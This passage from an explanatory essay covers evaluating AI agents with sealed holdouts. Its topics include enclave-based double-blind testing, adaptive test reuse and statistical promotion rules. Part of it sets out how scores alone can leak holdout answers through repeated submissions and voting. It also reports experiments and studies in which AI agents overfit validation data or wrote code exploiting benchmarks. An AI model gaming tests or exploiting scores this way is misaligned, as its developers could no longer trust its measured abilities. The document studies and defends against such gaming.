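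Artificial Analysis also has to send these private tasks to the provider of each proprietary model it tests, because it reaches the model through the provider's online service. The tasks stay secret only if the provider doesn't keep them, and Artificial Analysis can't check that from outside.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that either the evaluator had to show its questions to the model's owner, or the owner had to hand over the model's weights. Contracts and promises not to log the questions reduced the risk, but one side still had to trust the other. Google DeepMind and its partners tried to solve this problem with hardware.

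The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model. AVERI, an institute that works on independent AI auditing, ran the first evaluation, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated both evaluations. The table is based on OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

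| Organisation | What it supplied | What stayed hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights | The prompts and the model's responses |
| AVERI | The first evaluation, with prompts from MLCommons | The weights |
| MLCommons, a benchmark consortium | Unreleased prompts for AVERI's evaluation | The weights |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | The second evaluation, with its own prompts | The weights |

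Both evaluations ran on graphics processors in Google's cloud, inside an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the operator can't read. Such an evaluation has these steps.

1. Each side submits its confidential material and the code it wants to run.
2. Each side reviews and approves the code, including what it will output at the end.
3. The enclave starts, and the hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded. It signs this hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
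4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved code. If both are right, it releases the key that decrypts its material inside the enclave.
5. The model answers the prompts there, and only the approved results leave.

Steps 3 and 4 are *attestation*, which guarantees that a genuine chip is running exactly the code that both sides approved, in protected memory. If Google had altered the code to copy the prompts, the hash would have changed and the evaluators could have withheld their key. Attestation therefore connects the approved files to the actual run, which a published hash alone does not do.

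It doesn't show that the approved code is free of flaws that could leak prompts through the results. It also doesn't show that the weights are those of the model customers use. To show that, Google would have to publish a hash of the weights it serves and have the enclave check it. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker, and the evaluators have to trust that Google, which runs the cloud, can't bypass the protection.

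The pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial in which, according to OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested the same approach with GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset. Both were already public, whereas in the pilot each side had something to lose. But the pilot used a small model and sets of prompts, so two harder cases remain untested: a model so large that it needs many machines, and an agent like the repair agent, which runs tools and other people's code during the test.

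### The price of secrecy

Outsiders can't check sealed tasks for errors. They found many in SWE-Bench Pro because 731 of its tasks were public. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's audit of the whole public set. The post classes 15 to 24 percent of the cases as unsolvable and reports that the maintainers never replied when told of the problem. If those tasks had been private, developers would have seen only a score of 80.3 percent and couldn't have known that some of the passes were on broken tasks.

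The custodian may also have an interest in the result. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, created FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that makes up 15 percent of Artificial Analysis' index. Nothing suggests that the test is biased, but the more of it is kept secret, the less competitors can check. A company's own testing team may want a colleague's candidate to succeed or be reluctant to admit mistakes in its tasks.

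A team can limit both problems by letting an outside reviewer inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. It can also publish a few examples, as Artificial Analysis does for AA-Briefcase. The repair agent's custodian could also release each holdout after its last use. Anyone could then check the old tasks for errors and compare them with the hashes published before the test. The team can't reuse a released holdout, so it has to keep writing new tasks.

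### Why a sealed test can still stop being useful

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether private benchmarks last longer than public ones. A benchmark is *saturated* when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest it seems to allow. The study measures this with an index,

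*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference. If the top five models are almost tied, *R* is near 0 and *S* is near 1. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high.

The estimate that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of tasks, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate, and 1,000 tasks count as about 32. If the best model solves 80 percent of those 1,000 tasks and the fifth-best solves 77 percent, the saturation index is 0.92. It would be 0.07 if all 1,000 tasks were counted. When the study counted every task, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, but their order changed little.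 The order is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how many are saturated.

The study found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But it included only 4 private benchmarks and 56 public ones. Even if none of the 4 private benchmarks had been saturated, 4 benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6 percent of the time. The study could hardly have detected a benefit from secrecy, so it is weak evidence that private benchmarks saturate just as fast as public ones.

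Even a firm result of that kind wouldn't show that sealing is pointless, because saturation and leakage are different problems. Leakage raises a score above the model's real ability, while saturation makes the best models' scores too similar to compare. If the incumbent and the candidate each solve 990 of 1,000 sealed tasks through skill alone, the holdout is saturated but nothing has leaked. If the candidate has memorised 100 answers and solves 780 tasks to the incumbent's 700, those answers have leaked, but the holdout isn't saturated and the candidate seems to win easily.

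Leakage can cause saturation, for instance when every leading model has memorised the same answers. But even a well-sealed holdout becomes too easy once models are capable enough, as happened with *Infinity Machine*'s held-out tasks. The team then needs harder tasks, or more of them if the two systems differ only slightly.

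## How often can a sealed holdout be reused?

The repair agent's team doesn't have the resources to write 1,000 new holdout tasks for every candidate, so it will want to judge several candidates on the same ones. Even if nobody sees the tasks, the developers see each result and use it to build the next candidate. After enough rounds of this *adaptive reuse*, a candidate may do better on these particular tasks than on the work they represent.

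### How scores alone give away the answers

Imagine a holdout of 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers somebody chose by tossing a coin. No system can expect to get more than 50 percent on new questions of this kind. But someone who never reads the questions can still score about 69 percent on the holdout:

1. Submit 400 sets of random answers and note each score.
2. Reverse every set that scored below half, so that each yes becomes a no.
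3. For each question, take the majority answer of the 400 sets.

By luck, a random set's score differs from 50 percent by about 1.3 points on average. After the reversals, the average set scores 51.3 percent, so each set gives a very weak hint about every answer. Voting combines these hints. On any one question, the correct answer leads by about 10 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so it has about a 69 percent chance of winning. On new questions, the votes contain no information, and the score falls back to 50 percent.

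With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the average lead is about 0.8*k*/√*n* votes and the standard deviation is √*k*. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8√(*k*/*n*), and when *k* is much smaller than *n* this translates into a score of about

1/2 + 0.32√(*k*/*n*).

100 submissions give about 60 percent, and 400 roughly double the undeserved gain. Choosing the best of 400 random sets would give only about 55 percent, so most of that gain comes from using the scores to build a new set.

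*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them. In its simulated contest, 4,000 of 12,000 random labels determined the public score, which kept improving while the score on the other 8,000 stayed at chance. Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this unless it is coarser than about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels behind the public score, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

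A failed repair doesn't tell the repair agent's developers what the right one is. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) showed that the worst possible damage shrinks as the number of possible answers to each question grows. But the same trick works on the choice between two versions of the agent.

The incumbent and the candidate get different results on 105 of the 1,000 tasks. Suppose each version's result on a given task never changes. Without seeing any holdout task, a developer could write 400 arbitrary rules for choosing between the versions, such as using the candidate whenever the fault report has an even number of letters, and combine them by the same kind of vote. The combined rule would choose the right version on about 99 of the 105 tasks and solve 754 tasks in total. On 1,000 new tasks it would solve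 about 708, no better than tossing a coin between the two versions.

An automated search that keeps every change with a higher score and merges them does something similar, and a careful analyst can do so by accident. In a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 measurements unrelated to the label. The analyst kept measurements whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 that looked best in training. The resulting classifier scored over 63 percent on the holdout and about 50 percent on fresh data.

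### Answering with less information

The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues reveals information about the holdout to developers only when the results on their own data are misleading. The repair agent's custodian would use it as follows.

1. Score the candidate on both the development set and the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points, report the development score, which the developers already know.
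3. If they differ by more, report the holdout score with a small random amount added, and take one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The custodian also adds noise to the threshold so that developers can't work out the holdout score by probing for the exact cutoff. The noise makes each answer almost independent of any single task. This property, called *differential privacy*, prevents developers from fitting their candidates to particular tasks. In theory, the number of questions the holdout can answer grows exponentially with its size, as long as the two scores rarely disagree.

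In the simulation, the method prevented the false 63 percent. When 20 of the measurements really were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. But Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires. By the proof's formula, giving 100 answers accurate to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of five disagreements, would require almost 28 million holdout items. An answer can also be wrong by about as much as the threshold, so the team can use this method to detect an inflated development score but not to confirm a gain of 1.5 points.

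Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for public leaderboards. It aims to report an accurate score only for the best submission so far. If a new candidate beats the best score by a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old one. With *k* submissions and *n* holdout examples, the worst-case error is roughly proportional to the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, so extra submissions add little error. Hardt (2017) added randomness in *Climbing a shaky ladder* and reduced the error further on large holdouts.

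One version of the Ladder calculates its margin from the data as *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the new candidate and the best so far. For the repair agent, *s* is about 0.32 and the margin is 1 point, or 10 tasks. The candidate leads by 15 tasks, so the custodian would publish its score of 715. That alone wouldn't justify promoting it, because a candidate no better than the best so far would clear this margin about 16 percent of the time even on fresh tasks.

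The Ladder resisted the simulated attack because each lucky success raises the score that the next random set has to beat. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a machine-learning contest on the website Kaggle, and the rankings barely changed. That contest had little overfitting to prevent, so the test shows only that the Ladder does little harm in such a contest.

A team with many accounts can get around the Ladder if each account has its own. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of holdout items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten groups in one company that tune against the same holdout and share what they learn would cause the same problem.

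The *one-bit* version reveals even less, because the custodian says only whether the candidate improved on the best so far. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, explain why pass-or-fail answers leak so little. Before opening the holdout, developers could write down what they would try after one failure, after two failures and so on. They would depart from this list only after a pass, so until then the holdout works as well as an unused one for every candidate on it.

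This kind of holdout can therefore reject a huge number of bad candidates, but it is used up once a few candidates pass. For any candidate that passes, Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest using a second holdout to calculate a p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as strong.

### What a short record guarantees

These arguments lead to a formula called a *description-length bound*:

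ε = √(ln(2*M*/δ) / 2*n*).

Here *n* is the number of holdout items, and *M* is the number of possible records of replies, counted before the test. δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and ε is the largest gap it allows between a score on the holdout and the true score. Both scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

For a single candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap larger than ε to 2e^(−2*n*ε²). If the replies can form only *M* different records, the search can reach at most *M* different candidates. The chance that any of them has such a gap is at most *M* times that limit. Setting this product equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

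Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, work this out for one-bit replies with 5,000 items, at most 50 queries and at most 7 improvements. The first query always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to beat. By the seventh improvement, the six after the first could have fallen on any of the other 49 queries, which gives 13,983,816 possible records. Dividing a 5 percent chance of failure equally among the seven improvements gives these margins in percentage points. The last column applies the same formula to a holdout the size of the repair agent's.

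| Improvement | Possible records | Margin with 5,000 items | Margin with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Second | 49 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 | 10.5 |

If the developers saw all 50 exact scores on the 5,000 items instead, the margin would be about 21 points. The limits on queries and improvements must be fixed beforehand, because choosing them after seeing the record would invalidate the guarantee. Sun and colleagues build on the same idea in REUSE, their method for deciding promotions on a reused test set.

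### What happened to heavily reused benchmarks

In 2019, two groups of researchers found that reuse had damaged public benchmarks much less than the worst case in these formulas, which would have made the benchmarks useless long ago.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had reused the original test sets for almost a decade. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

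The pattern of these losses doesn't fit severe overfitting. Later models had more chance to adapt to the old images, so overfitting should have made them lose the most, but they tended to lose less. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent on ImageNet, while the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Their method can't rule out a similar amount of overfitting in every model, but that wouldn't have changed the ranking.

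The overall order of the models hardly changed, though small leads were less reliable. The top ImageNet model had led the fourth-placed one by 0.4 points, but both scored 72.2 on the new images. Promotion decisions often depend on leads of about that size.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), avoided the problem of harder images by using 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores while they work, and a private part, which decides the winner. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

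In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores agreed closely across all submissions. The exception had a faulty split. Overfitting would matter most among the top tenth of submissions. In that group, the clearest case of overfitting in the four largest competitions was an insurance contest, where public scores were about 1 point too high. Larger gaps occurred mainly where the test set was tiny, with 90 public examples in one case, or where the organisers hadn't split it at random.

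Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable, and their evidence supports that doubt for large test sets and broad comparisons. But a 1-point error would account for most of the repair agent's 1.5-point lead. Kaggle contestants also had a reason not to optimize for the public score, because they knew a private test would decide the prize.

The effect may be small for more than one reason. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) partly credits the fact that models make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer distinct attempts. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder.

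*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reports similar results for automated search. Over up to 200 rounds of searching for good model settings, performance on the reused data and on separate test data improved together, with only small gaps. But a search over a fixed set of settings has far fewer ways to exploit a test than an agent that writes its own code.

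### Research agents that describe their methods in a few words

Bertran and colleagues tested such agents on eight datasets, with problems such as predicting income from census data, recognising images, generating images and modelling language. Each dataset had training data, a *validation set* whose results the agent could see repeatedly, and a held-out set that only the researchers used. The researchers think the agents didn't overfit because good methods are short. A method that fits into a few words can't contain much information about particular test items.

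In the first experiment, copies of Claude Opus took three roles.

1. An explorer rewrote a training program for up to several hundred rounds. It saw its score on the validation set after each round, but never the examples.
2. Another agent read the explorer's records and summarised the method in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A fresh agent received only that summary and the training data, and trained its own model.

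The explorer reached a new best score 41 times, and Bertran and colleagues tested a summary of each version. In 38 cases, a fresh agent given the summary matched the explorer or came within 5 percent of its score. The summaries did carry the method, since fresh agents with an empty summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. One recipe for a language model, with about 30 choices, still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not to 8.

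However, 5 percent is a generous allowance. Where the explorer had 94 percent accuracy, a fresh agent with 89.3 percent would count as a match, so this test would miss an inflated gain of 1 or 2 points. Directly comparing the explorer's scores on the validation and untouched sets gives better evidence, and those scores stayed close on all eight datasets.

The second experiment replaced the scores with one-bit replies, and the explorer did as well as before or slightly better on every dataset. On the five classification datasets, scores on the validation and untouched sets differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. These gaps were within the guaranteed margins, which a tighter formula for high accuracies had narrowed to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Some of the 1.9 points may be due to chance, but a gap of that size would be larger than the repair agent's lead. The validation sets were also 5 to 50 times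 as large as the agent's holdout.

In the third experiment, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting. They told the explorer that its sole objective was to maximise the validation score, and let it read the validation examples and their answers. For five of the datasets they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, and deliberately made some of the labels wrong.

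The explorers trained directly on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on the untouched set. A fresh agent working from a 128-token summary couldn't reproduce these false gains. Its score fell more than 5 percent short of the explorer's at all 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. A team could use the same check on its own agents, but it would have to train each suspicious candidate again.

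The first two experiments are reassuring for a team running an ordinary search. Their explorers had a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric, and they couldn't see the validation examples. The third experiment changed both the instruction and the access to those examples, and often the data as well, so it doesn't isolate the harm caused by the instruction. All the exploits needed direct access to the examples, which a sealed holdout prevents.

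No experiment has yet tested an agent that receives only scores and is told to maximise them at all costs, which would settle the matter. The voting trick shows that scores are enough for an agent that looks for a way to exploit them. An agent may look for one without being told to maximise its score at all costs. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier models searching for better programs wrote code that exploited the benchmark, although nothing in their instructions encouraged it.

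A system that improves itself and promotes whatever scores highest is closer to this untested case than to the neutral search, because selection favours any change that raises the score, including an exploit. For such a system, relying on the one-bit guarantee is safer than relying on the good behaviour of past explorers. The guarantee holds whatever the agent is trying to do, as long as the agent learns about the holdout only from the replies.

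### When to retire a holdout

The simplest approach is to write a budget into the promotion rule and retire the holdout when the budget runs out. The budget should limit passes more strictly than attempts. With 5,000 items and one-bit replies, doubling the attempts from 50 to 100 widens the final margin from 4.7 to 5.1 points, while doubling the passes from 7 to 14 instead widens it to 5.7.

*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) derives the size of a holdout from the number of updates a team plans to accept and the loss it will tolerate. By the formula above, a margin of 1.5 points after 50 queries and 7 improvements requires about 49,000 items, which is more repair tasks than a team could realistically write. Comparing two systems on the same tasks can require fewer, but a team with 1,000 tasks can't get a useful worst-case guarantee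 for small gains and needs another way to detect overfitting.

A custodian can keep a second sealed set in reserve. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends basing final results only on examples for which contestants never received a score. The repair agent's custodian could hold back 1,000 tasks in this way and use them to check the main holdout after every few promotions.

That check should compare the incumbent's lead over the original agent on each set rather than raw scores, because the new tasks may be harder, as Recht and colleagues found. Suppose the incumbent leads by 100 tasks on the old holdout but by only 60 on the reserve. If the two versions get different results on about 300 tasks in each set, the standard error is about 17 tasks for each lead and about 24 for the difference between them. The drop of 40 is suspicious but could be chance, while a drop of 80 would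 be strong evidence that the agent had adapted to the old tasks.

The reserve also gets used up, because it starts to influence the candidates once the developers learn that the lead shrank and change the agent in response. The custodian can delay this by reporting only whether the old holdout is still fit for use.

The team should retire the holdout early if a check like this fails, or if anyone who builds candidates sees results for individual tasks. It can then add the retired tasks to the development set.

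Replacing 250 of the 1,000 tasks every few months takes less work than replacing them all, and it suits a company that receives new fault reports every week. But the other 750 tasks have already influenced the agent, and a total score would hide any difference between its results on old and new tasks. The custodian should therefore also compare the candidate's lead on the new tasks with its lead on the old ones, though with 250 new tasks, only a large difference would be convincing.

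## How much evidence should a promotion require?

Suppose the repair agent's holdout is new, so nothing has leaked and no earlier result has shaped the candidate. The candidate solves 60 tasks that the incumbent fails, and the incumbent solves 45 that the candidate fails. Whether the developers should promote the candidate depends on how easily chance could produce that lead and how many other candidates had the same opportunity to get one.

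### A coin toss for every disagreement

A *paired comparison* runs both systems on the same tasks and counts those on which their results differ. If the two systems were equally good across all the work that the holdout represents, each of the 105 disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The *paired sign test* calculates how often 105 tosses would give at least 60 heads:

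*p* = [C(105, 60) + C(105, 61) + … + C(105, 105)] / 2¹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.086,

where C(105, *k*) is the number of ways to get *k* heads. A candidate no better than the incumbent would do this well in about 9 percent of tests. To meet the customary 5 percent level, the candidate would need 62 wins against 43.

Pairing makes the test much more precise. If the developers had run the two systems on separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference would have been about 2 points instead of 1, and they would have needed four times as many tasks to get the same precision.

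Even with pairing, 1,000 tasks are too few for a gain this small. The number of tasks that gives a real improvement an 80 percent chance of passing at the 5 percent level is about

*n* = 6.2 × *d*/Δ²,

where *d* is the share of tasks on which the results differ and Δ is the true gain. For a gain of 1.5 points and a disagreement rate of 10.5 percent, this comes to about 2,900 tasks. Very small tests can even put candidates in the wrong order. Verma mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

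The probability that the candidate is no better also depends on how good the team's candidates usually are, so the 9 percent does not measure it. Suppose the candidates' true gains over the incumbent follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. A candidate that leads by 15 tasks then has about an 85 percent chance of being better. If the average candidate is instead 1 point worse than the incumbent, the same lead gives only a 62 percent chance. A team that considers false promotions and false rejections equally harmful would promote the candidate in both cases. If it considers false promotions ten times as harmful, it needs a 91 percent chance and would not promote the candidate in either case.

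### The winner's curse

Suppose the developers wrote eight versions of the review prompt, ran them all on the holdout and reported the best. Even if none is better than the incumbent, the chance that at least one wins 60 or more of its 105 disagreements is 1 − 0.914⁸, or 51 percent, if their results are independent. On average, the best of the eight would lead by about 15 tasks, the same lead the developers found.

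The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 percent by the number of candidates. Each version must then pass at the 0.625 percent level, which requires 66 wins against 39 losses. Versions of one agent tend to share their mistakes, so the true chance of a lucky winner is probably below 51 percent and the correction is stricter than necessary.

When people pick a winner by its score, that score tends to exceed its true performance, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*. It affects real improvements too. A candidate that is truly better by 10 tasks in 1,000 would pass the 62-to-43 test only about 22 percent of the time, and when it passed, its measured lead would average about 24 tasks. Developers who used that lead to forecast the benefit to customers would predict more than twice the true benefit.

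The developers can avoid the winner's curse by choosing the winner on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. For the repair agent, they could pick the best of the eight prompts on the development set and test only that one on the holdout. The ordinary 62-to-43 requirement would then apply, without any correction for the other seven.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a reporting method called SIREN. When a search for prompts ends, SIREN freezes the shortlist and repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks into two parts. Each time, it uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to measure them, and it then averages the results. In tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, reporting the winner's own score could be too optimistic and could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

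SIREN is better suited to judging a tuning method than to deciding on a single candidate. With the settings used in the main experiments, a prompt that scores 72 percent gets only 2 percent more weight than one that scores 70, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist.

### AlphaGo Zero's 55 percent rule

One of the best-known promotion rules comes from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. It learned without human games by playing against itself, with its best version so far generating the games. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest version played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won 55 percent of them. An equally strong version would win 220 or more of the 400 games about 2.6 percent of the time, so the rule was about twice as strict as the customary 5 percent significance level.

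A version whose true win rate was exactly 55 percent would have passed only about half the time. DeepMind could tolerate missing such gains because training continued and soon produced a stronger version to test. Each evaluation also used new games, so later versions couldn't adapt to a fixed set of test tasks.

DeepMind dropped the promotion test within months. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which keeps a single network, updates it continually and always plays with the latest version. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. A program can therefore become very strong without a promotion test, but the result doesn't show that the test was useless, because DeepMind changed several other parts of the method at the same time.

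The later Go program KataGo promotes a new network if it wins at least 100 of 200 games, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). An equally strong network passes that test 53 percent of the time, so the test mainly keeps out networks that are clearly worse. *SAI* (2019) describes another Go program that promoted every new network without a test and still learned quickly and stably.

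These programs could use weak tests because a false promotion during training does little harm. A slightly worse network generates some slightly worse games until the next one replaces it. A false promotion of the repair agent would affect its customers for much longer.

### Tests that may stop early

A developer whose candidate has won 60 to 45 will be tempted to run another 1,000 tasks and test again. A candidate that is no better than the baseline then has more than a 5 percent chance of passing, because only failing candidates get a second chance. If the developer tests at the 5 percent level after 1,000 tasks and again after 2,000, such a candidate passes about 8 percent of the time. If the developer kept adding tasks and retesting without limit, it would eventually pass.

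A *sequential test* is designed to account for repeated checks. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the Stockfish project uses for its patches, compares two specific hypotheses. For the repair agent, these might be that the candidate wins 50 percent or 60 percent of the disagreements. A win is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and a loss is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. The developers start at 1 and multiply by 1.2 after each win and by 0.8 after each loss. If they accept a 5 percent chance of each kind of error, they promote the candidate when the product reaches 19 and reject it when the product falls to 1/19.

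After 60 wins and 45 losses the product is about 2.5, so the test would continue. A test with a fixed number of disagreements would need about 265 to tell the two hypotheses apart with the same error rates. The sequential test needs about 130 on average, whichever hypothesis is true, because it stops early when the results are clear.

Chess programmers work with the logarithm of the product, which turns the limits into +2.94 and −2.94. The online guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* describes a test of a 0 Elo gain against a 5 Elo gain. The test ended after 4,186 games, with 1,197 wins, 1,030 losses and an estimated gain of 14 Elo, give or take 8. The guide warns against trusting that estimate, since the test only establishes which of the two hypotheses fits better. A test that stops as soon as the results look good tends to stop when luck has inflated them, so the winner's curse applies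 here as well.

### PACE treats evidence as a bet

Another way to understand the sequential test is to imagine a gambler who bets on the candidate. The gambler starts with $1 and stakes a fifth of the money on each disagreement, so a win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair or worse, and the gambler ends up with at most $1 on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above $1.

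*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces this limit to the mathematician Jean Ville, who called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) credits Herbert Robbins with moving from tests with one fixed stopping rule to tests that stay valid whenever someone stops them. With such a test, the developers may even stop "when your boss tells you to", as *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) puts it.

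ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies this kind of test to agents that revise their own prompts. The usual rule for such agents, greedy acceptance, keeps any change that raises the score on a small set of tasks. PACE instead stakes half of the gambler's money on each disagreement:

1. Start with $1 for each new candidate.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same task, and skip the task if they get the same result.
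3. Multiply the money by 1.5 if the candidate wins and by 0.5 if it loses.
4. Promote the candidate as soon as the money reaches $20, and reject it if the tasks run out first.

Seven straight wins give $17.09 and eight give $25.63, so eight are enough. If the candidate loses once before then, it needs ten wins in total.

In the controlled experiments, ZayxShawn put one harmful instruction into the prompt of a small language model that solved school mathematics problems. A second model proposed edits, and only removing that instruction would bring a large gain. The promotion rules used 40 problems, and another 120 were used to check each promotion afterwards. Over five runs with each of two model sizes, greedy acceptance promoted 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, 30 to 42 percent of them false. PACE promoted only the real improvement in every run.

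With the smaller model, PACE and greedy acceptance ended with the same accuracy, 57 points above where they started. With the larger one, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much that five runs are too few to establish a difference. PACE also used about 18 percent fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied by chance. Greedy acceptance still promoted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72 to 100 percent were false according to the later check. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE promoted fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed within a point of its starting value.

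These results are strong evidence against greedy acceptance on small test sets, but weaker evidence for betting in particular. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did just as well in the controlled runs. The improvement in those runs was also so large that any sensible test would have detected it. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained all 18.

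A stake of one half is much too high for gains as small as the repair agent's. After 60 wins and 45 losses, the gambler would have about a tenth of a cent. At that stake, the money tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63 percent of its disagreements, but the repair agent's candidate won 57 percent. If 57 percent is its true rate, the gambler would have at most a one-in-four chance of ever reaching $20, however many tasks the developers ran.

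The best stake for that win rate is one seventh. It would have turned $1 into $2.93, and reaching $20 would take about 290 disagreements, which would require about 2,800 tasks. The developers have to choose the stake before the test, based on the smallest gain they would care about.

The threshold of $20 can also be too strict. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that a lower threshold is enough if the developers fix the test's maximum length in advance. Suppose a test set gives only ten disagreements. Under PACE's rule, a candidate no better than the incumbent could reach $20 only by winning the first eight, which has at most a 1 in 256 chance. If the developers gave up the option of continuing past ten disagreements, they could lower the threshold to $8, which six straight wins would reach, and still keep the chance of a false promotion below 4 percent.

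### REUSE budgets for every possible history

PACE limits the chance of error for one candidate at a time and does not account for adaptive reuse. Sun and colleagues propose REUSE to address that problem. It is meant to provide a stronger guarantee that, with 95 percent probability, every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement.

In each round, the agent proposes several candidates, and REUSE compares each with the incumbent using the paired sign test on a fixed evaluation set. If any pass, it promotes the one with the largest gain. REUSE reports to the agent which candidate it promoted, if any, but never reports a score. As with the one-bit replies described earlier, the agent's later candidates can depend on the evaluation set only through past decisions.

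REUSE allows for every list that could have occurred. In round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates per round, each candidate gets an error budget of

δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)].

Here α is the error allowed for the whole run. C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* is the number of different histories with *p* promotions, and the remaining factor of *K* covers the candidates in the current round. The terms *t*(*t* + 1) and (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) make the budgets shrink fast enough that their total never exceeds α, even if the run never ends. REUSE spends half of each budget on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the gain.

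With *n* tasks and a disagreement rate of *d*, the smallest true gain that the test can reliably detect is about

Δ = √(2*d* ln(2/δ) / *n*).

With α = 0.05, eight candidates per round, 2,000 tasks and 10 percent disagreement, δ in round 1 is 0.05/(2 × 2 × 8), or about 0.0016, and the detectable gain is 2.7 points. If the two systems disagree on 200 tasks, the candidate has to win at least 123 of them.

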